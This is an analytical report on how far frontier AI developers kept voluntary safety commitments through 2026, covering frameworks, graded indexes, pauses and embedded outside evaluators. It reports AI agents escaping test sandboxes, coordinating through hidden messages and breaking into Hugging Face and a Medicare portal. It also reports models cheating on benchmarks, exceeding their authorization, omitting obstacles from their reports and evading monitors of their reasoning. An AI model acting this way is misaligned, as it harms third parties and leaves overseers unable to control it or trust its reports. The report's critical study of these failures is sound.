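The results on information sharing matter more to competitors. Nine companies had shared safety information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

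The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company with a low score may have good practices that it had not disclosed. A high score can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92.2% across all the companies, but only half of them made models that produce either, and the average among those eight was 83.9%.

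The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten develop few models of their own, so the promises about model weights were a poor fit for them. The scores also do not show which companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments and which would have acted the same way anyway.

### Missed deadlines

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than undated promises because they set a deadline of February 2025. At least nine of the sixteen original signatories published a safety framework or a draft by then. Six others, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, were still missing from METR's survey in December 2025.

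Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. These are the clearest breaches in the record, because the companies only had to publish a document by a set date. Even if some signatories had little to write about, a competitor should not rely much on a signature given at a summit.

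Some safety reports on individual models have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Developers promised public reports in the White House commitments, but the first signatories' promise covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. OpenAI's excuse fits that wording fairly well. Google's "experimental" label is a weaker excuse, since Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and people were already using it.

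OpenAI made a stricter promise the day after it released GPT-4.1. The Decoder reported that the company planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day the company released the model. Publishing on time is a modest achievement, but competitors can verify it without OpenAI's help.

Counting missed deadlines would be a poor way to compare companies because a company that promises less can look more reliable. Anthropic admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days late, while xAI had no stated testing schedule and therefore no deadline to miss.

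### Grades and tests by outsiders

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. It averaged the experts' grades to score each company in six areas, then averaged those six scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
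|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The grades measure how good a company's practices look, not whether it keeps its word. Z.ai received a D− for a safety framework it has not published, largely because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company can decline to endorse the call without breaking any promise. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

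According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as suggesting that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

A revision can be hard to classify as stricter or looser. OpenAI once said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Since April 2025, its rules have allowed it to release even a model with Critical abilities if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules might lead to the same decision. OpenAI changed its text before it released Astra, so the release did not breach the old rule. A competitor should still discount any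 promise that a company will not have to honour for several years, because the company could revise it first.

Another approach is to test how models behave, regardless of what companies promise. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks launched by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. No framework described so far promises a particular rate, so none of these results is a breach, but they are good evidence of how much care each developer took, at least with its released models.

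### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack tested OpenAI's framework more severely than anything before it. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws when its agents escaped from their isolated test computers, began working together without permission and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

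| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage, unaware of what the messages mean |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the affected service |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
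| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own security monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Outsiders know more about this case than about almost any other. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published a separate report on why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI also admitted that it had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

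It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported two accusations. The more serious is that the main model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the text supported this. Nathan Calvin and Wildeford also pressed OpenAI to explain why the model would not qualify as Critical.

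Johnson conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not meet the framework's first test for Critical, which requires flaws "of all severity levels". The second test, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, fits the July attack better, but OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not well defended.

When OpenAI first disclosed its role in the incident, it promised to take the matter to its safety committees under the framework. Its public summary in August compares the main model to GPT-5.6 Sol in scale but does not rate it, and OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September the company called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, which implies it had rated the July model lower. A competitor can't tell whether OpenAI had good technical reasons for a lower rating or wanted to avoid the duty to halt.

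The other accusation concerns the High level, where OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol. At that level, the framework also calls for protection against a misaligned model when a company uses the model heavily for its own research. In February, critics said OpenAI lacked this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. The July models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI can no longer use that defence. It might still say that a test is not the kind of internal use the clause describes. This accusation is the stronger of the two, but the clause is too loosely worded to treat a breach as proven.

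The attack also exposed a gap in the framework, which sets duties according to what a model can do and whether the company plans to release it. A company could keep its promises about releases and still lose control of a model during a test. The July tests were dangerous because OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its abilities and was monitoring the tests less closely than its products.

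The case gives rivals reason to worry about OpenAI's ability to contain its models, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it and published a timeline showing that its own staff had missed the signs in May, which a company trying to hide the failure would be very unlikely to do.

*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is a weak source for the details. A reorganisation need not breach the framework, as long as someone still does the work. But a competitor that trusted the old team would have to decide again whether to trust whoever replaced it.

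### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to disclose another incident. In June 2026 its agents got into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI revealed this only after the Hugging Face attack. The timeline it published on 26 August begins in May but does not include the portal incident.

The delay could damage trust in OpenAI's honesty, if it knew about the access and kept quiet, or in its monitoring, if it had not yet found out. The published promises described so far would not show which happened, because OpenAI's reports come out when it launches a model and these agents were not a new product. California's 15-day deadline applies only to incidents that the state's law classes as critical. The late disclosure was a serious failure towards the people responsible for the portal, but it does not clearly breach the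 framework.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused its own work several times during the same months. Some of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | Not clearly |
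| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The attack, and signs of Critical ability in Astra | Partly |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with some still on hold on 18 August | Signs of Critical ability | Largely |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's escape on 20 September | Not clearly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a successor on 17 November | Poor results in internal tests | Not clearly |

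OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and the first results from Astra as separate reasons for slowing down, and describes the new approach as going beyond the existing framework. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. New monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert that it is a false alarm.

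These measures are expensive, and the framework did not specify them. A competitor reading it in June could not have predicted a two-week pause in training, but could have predicted restrictions on Astra in August, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development. Astra is therefore the best example of the framework influencing OpenAI's behaviour.

But the order of events leaves some doubt. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical ability, but it did not yet rate the model Critical. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new rules while other work stopped. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. So when OpenAI gave Astra the rating that would trigger the promise to halt, it already had safeguards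 that it considered sufficient.

Gathering more evidence may have taken 25 days. If so, OpenAI behaved well by restricting Astra before it was sure. But a company that wanted to avoid a full halt could act in the same way, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI kept its promise that the rating would come with safeguards, but only its own staff know when the evidence became strong enough for that rating.

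OpenAI also published some test results to support its decision to release Astra. It gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when it is being evaluated. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

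### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had already isolated its research systems in response to the July attack, so this was a second failure of the same kind within about ten weeks. OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

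The figure of 11 days for the early-autumn pause comes from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said that, as of mid-November, training had resumed "only recently", which fits poorly with a pause that short and that early. The reports may refer to different parts of the work. Outsiders cannot check, because a company's computers look the same from outside whether they are training a model or serving customers.

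In late September OpenAI also abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had shown problems with the model's safety, alignment and handling of tasks. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

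This decision is more impressive than the pauses in training, because OpenAI rejected a product over a weakness that the public had not yet discovered. But the decision is hard to attribute to the framework, which does not track misalignment as a separate category. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a misleading account of its work, and another incident two months after the attack on Hugging Face would have been especially damaging.

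OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. Without a published standard for honest reporting, a competitor can't tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI accepted a lower score.

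OpenAI also admits in the same system card that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement. In some tests, the card reports, the model also evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model meets the threshold, but expects this kind of monitoring to have little value, now or soon, in the cases that matter most. The evasion result is awkward for OpenAI, which expanded that monitoring after the July attack, but a company that wanted only to look safe would probably have left it out.

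OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, presents the training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 as part of a policy of pacing its work. The company has since used the September pause to argue for shared rules. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before each new level of capability, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. The loss was probably not crippling, since the company soon claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work.

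### Anthropic's paused training environments

At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Its policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so this pause, like the Mythos delay, was a response to a danger that the policy did not cover. Most public information about the pause's length and extent comes from Anthropic.

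Both companies therefore showed more restraint in 2026 than their frameworks clearly required. A competitor might find this reassuring, since it suggests that the companies' leaders care about more than the wording of their frameworks. But voluntary restraint is harder to rely on, because a company that decides next time that a pause is unnecessary would not be breaking a commitment.

### What a rival could infer

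A pause is weaker evidence of sincerity when it follows a public disaster, because an insincere company would also have good reason to pause. In July OpenAI faced an angry victim, worried customers and possible legal action. Suppose 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would pause in that position, as with the milder commitment in the earlier example. A rival that was 50% confident of OpenAI's sincerity before the pause would again be only 60% confident after it, which is too low for the rival to hold back as well.

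Decisions that outsiders could not have forced deserve more weight. OpenAI volunteered its doubts about Astra in August, and in September it held back GPT-6.1. As an invented example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI is sincere, and that 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would have held back the model. The rival's estimate would then rise to 75%. This calculation treats the August and September decisions as independent, although the July attack probably influenced both. A rival that thinks OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 out of commercial caution would raise its estimate much less.

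A rival could reasonably expect OpenAI to stop work once it notices a serious problem, but doubt that it will notice in time. Even a rival that is 75% sure of OpenAI's sincerity has reason to be less sure that OpenAI's models are under control, because the attack in July and the escape in September are better evidence on that question and suggest that the models are not.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's longest known hold on a model lasted less than two months, and the company then released a stronger model. Anthropic delayed Mythos for four months, at a time when it believed it was ahead. Rivals most need to know what a company would do if waiting meant falling behind for good, and neither company has shown this yet.

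## Whether rivals can check each other and act together

Many of the doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 concern things that insiders know and competitors don't, such as when a training run stopped or how close a model came to a threshold. Letting a competitor's engineers inspect the evidence would also teach them how to build a better model, so a company can instead let a third party see it and report a conclusion. External evaluators do this by testing a developer's models or examining its safety work, and auditors check whether the developer follows its stated controls.

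### What an outsider needs to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst dangers. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave well during a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

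Apollo Research wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing its models.

The table suggests what an evaluator would need in order to confirm each main promise, and what the evaluator could then tell competitors without revealing how the developer builds its models.

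| Promise | Evidence the evaluator needs | What it could safely tell rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests for dangerous abilities | Test records, and the model without its safeguards | Which abilities the developer tested, and whether the evaluator got similar results |
| Model weights are secure | Access logs, security designs and the results of staged break-ins | Whether the staged break-ins succeeded |
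| Safeguards block misuse | The public version, the version for trusted customers, and records of misuse | How many hours of attack the safeguards withstood |
| The developer acts when a model crosses a threshold | Internal assessments, and staff accounts of the decision | Whether staff saw a crossing before the company acknowledged it |
| Training has stopped | Records of all the company's computing, including rented machines | The dates of the pause |
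| Nobody uses a new model for research for 14 days | Logs of when training ended and who used the model | Whether anyone used it early |
| The developer reports serious incidents | Its internal list of incidents, and private interviews with staff | How many serious incidents it left out |

Most of these answers would fit in a sentence and reveal little, although even a date can help a competitor guess when the next model will arrive. Judgements are harder to share. If an evaluator says that a developer has contained the risk of catastrophe, a competitor will want to know why, and the reasons may involve details of the training. An Anthropic co-founder gave this kind of reason for redacting so much of METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

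An imperfect check can be enough. In the earlier example, developer A holds back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose A initially puts that likelihood at 50%, takes B's present conduct as a guide to what B will do next, and knows that the evaluator clears 95% of companies that are keeping to their safeguards. A clean report on B will then lead A to hold back if the evaluator catches at least 53% of companies that are not keeping to their safeguards. If A starts at only 20%, the evaluator has to catch about 88%.

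### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct check in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published their results in parallel that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access through its developer API, without sharing model weights, and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

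OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer some factual questions up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors down, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

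Anthropic put OpenAI's models in invented situations and looked for flattery, cooperation with misuse and attempts at self-preservation. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly because they were more willing to help with misuse. Except for o3, every model, including Anthropic's own, had some tendency to flatter users.

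Both companies published results that were unflattering to their own products, which makes the findings easier to believe. But each knew its own models best and may have tested the other's less skilfully. The results were also soon out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before they were published. The exercise covered only how released models behave, so Anthropic could not learn from it whether OpenAI protected its weights, or what OpenAI would do if a model crossed a threshold.

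The cooperation also depended on goodwill. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Wired reported that Anthropic would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a check is unreliable if a competitor can withdraw it during a commercial dispute.

### Embedded evaluators

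On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow. Six days later, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluators credible. They argued that evaluators should have full editorial control, and that a developer should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make their pay depend on what they find. The developer should also bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.

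These conditions would allow a developer to pay a fixed fee. A fixed fee still leaves some risk, because an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer will want the contract renewed. METR has avoided this problem in the past by taking no payment from developers for its evaluations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety as well as trade secrets, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read.

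Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. If METR objected publicly, readers would at least know about the dispute.

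These terms could have been worse. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR had proposed private interviews with staff and timely publication. It promised in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would describe the limits of its access.

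Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. If a broken promise has left traces in three of a company's 100 projects, and the evaluators have time to examine 20 chosen at random, they have a 49% chance of opening at least one of the three. Examining five more projects would raise the chance to 58%, but a tip from an employee would help far more.

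OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the organisations may receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices |
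| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Planned work on model evaluations, attacks on safeguards, and whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
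| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these evaluators are less independent than others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, under which Accenture was to have about 30,000 of its own staff trained on Claude. The partnership appears to conflict with the open letter's condition on other business. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators.

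Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get the same access as employees. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still fulfill the pledge, but for now a competitor should count it as partly kept.

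METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each something about the other. Anthropic's matching clause says it must be as careful as its competitors if all of them can show that their risks are contained, and METR's work could eventually provide that evidence. But METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than at Anthropic, and the clause covers every competitor with a similar model. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also endorsed embedded evaluators in September, but the agreements announced so far are with Anthropic and OpenAI.

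### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators rely on a developer's staff to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak and Balesni each linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

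Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next.

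OpenAI denies all of this. It said an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

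Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and may be unable to explain the dismissal without revealing more of them. But an employer that wanted to punish criticism could make the same claim. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe. An engineer who isn't sure what she may say to an evaluator will probably say less, even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers.

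Anthropic has a clearer public rule for its own staff. They may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in the excluded categories. Such a rule protects the company's secrets and the employees who follow it.

### Sharing warnings

Companies can also exchange information about dangers without inspecting each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

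According to Infosecurity Magazine, by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. A prompt warning from the first company to notice could have led the others to check their own test environments. Public accounts don't make clear what the companies told each other privately, or when.

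Sharing a weakness is also a small step rivals can take to build trust. But members decide what to share, so a competitor can't treat silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Calls for an agreed slowdown

Some employees have asked the US government to pace AI development, which goes further than sharing information. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed the petition, "Pacing the Frontier". She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would imply roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total.

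A signature is fairly good evidence that an employee is sincere, since signing risks annoying their employer and they could lose money if development slows. It is much weaker evidence about the employer. A competitor might still be somewhat reassured that hundreds of people in the industry would welcome a slowdown and might object if their own company did not keep to it.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps in September: companies would embed outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic could begin the first step alone, but the second depends on its rivals.

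The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, described talk of AI destroying humanity as "irresponsible", and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Public support from three rivals is encouraging, but they did not have to give anything up to offer it, and they could still disagree about when the industry should slow down, by how much and who should go first.

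### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September agreed to a more modest kind of joint action, in which each would set up four layers of control over its own frontier models. In early December, they and the administration agreed on the first dates (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What it should do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
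| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines let competitors check on each other, since rivals will notice if a company has not named an auditor by January. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the result self-regulation. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure.

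The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute notes that it doesn't specify who decides whether internal controls are "robust". Two companies could therefore both comply even if one passed a demanding audit and the other an easy one. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives competitors the right to see the findings. To build trust between rivals, the companies would have to agree to publish at least the auditor's conclusions and the standard used to reach them.

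They have also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could build more trust than the audits, because a common standard would let a company compare its rivals' results with its own.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body to set such standards. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies.

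By the end of that month the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information had said the three companies hoped for a launch, but none of them is known to have announced it by early December. The Authority is therefore best treated as a plan, though some accounts describe it as if it already existed.

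The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

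Without a law behind it, the Authority could expel a member but could not stop that member from releasing models. It would have less power than the nuclear operators' institute, which can turn to a federal regulator. Even so, certifying auditors would fill a gap in the White House Accord. If one body approved every company's auditor and told all the auditors what to measure, a company would find it harder to choose a lenient auditor.

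The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that might later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements on developers. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it could offer technical knowledge that doesn't come from a competitor. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models among the gaps in Britain's system, so developers can refuse the institute access.

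### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest joint statement is the least demanding. On 4 December 2026, King Charles and several technology companies published ten principles that came out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies involved. The principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, for human responsibility over the most important decisions, and for "prudence at the frontier".

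The principles don't bind anyone. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they are meant to frame human values and limits without prescribing a system of regulation. Nvidia, whose chief executive objects to warnings of catastrophe, can endorse prudence as readily as Anthropic can, because the word doesn't commit either company to delaying anything. Competitors therefore learn almost nothing about a company from its support for the principles. Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) notes that this was the second time in three months that the king had brought technology leaders to Britain. Regular private meetings may help executives understand each other, which could be more valuable than the principles themselves.

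### What competition law allows

Antitrust law limits the agreements that competing companies can make, even for a good cause. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

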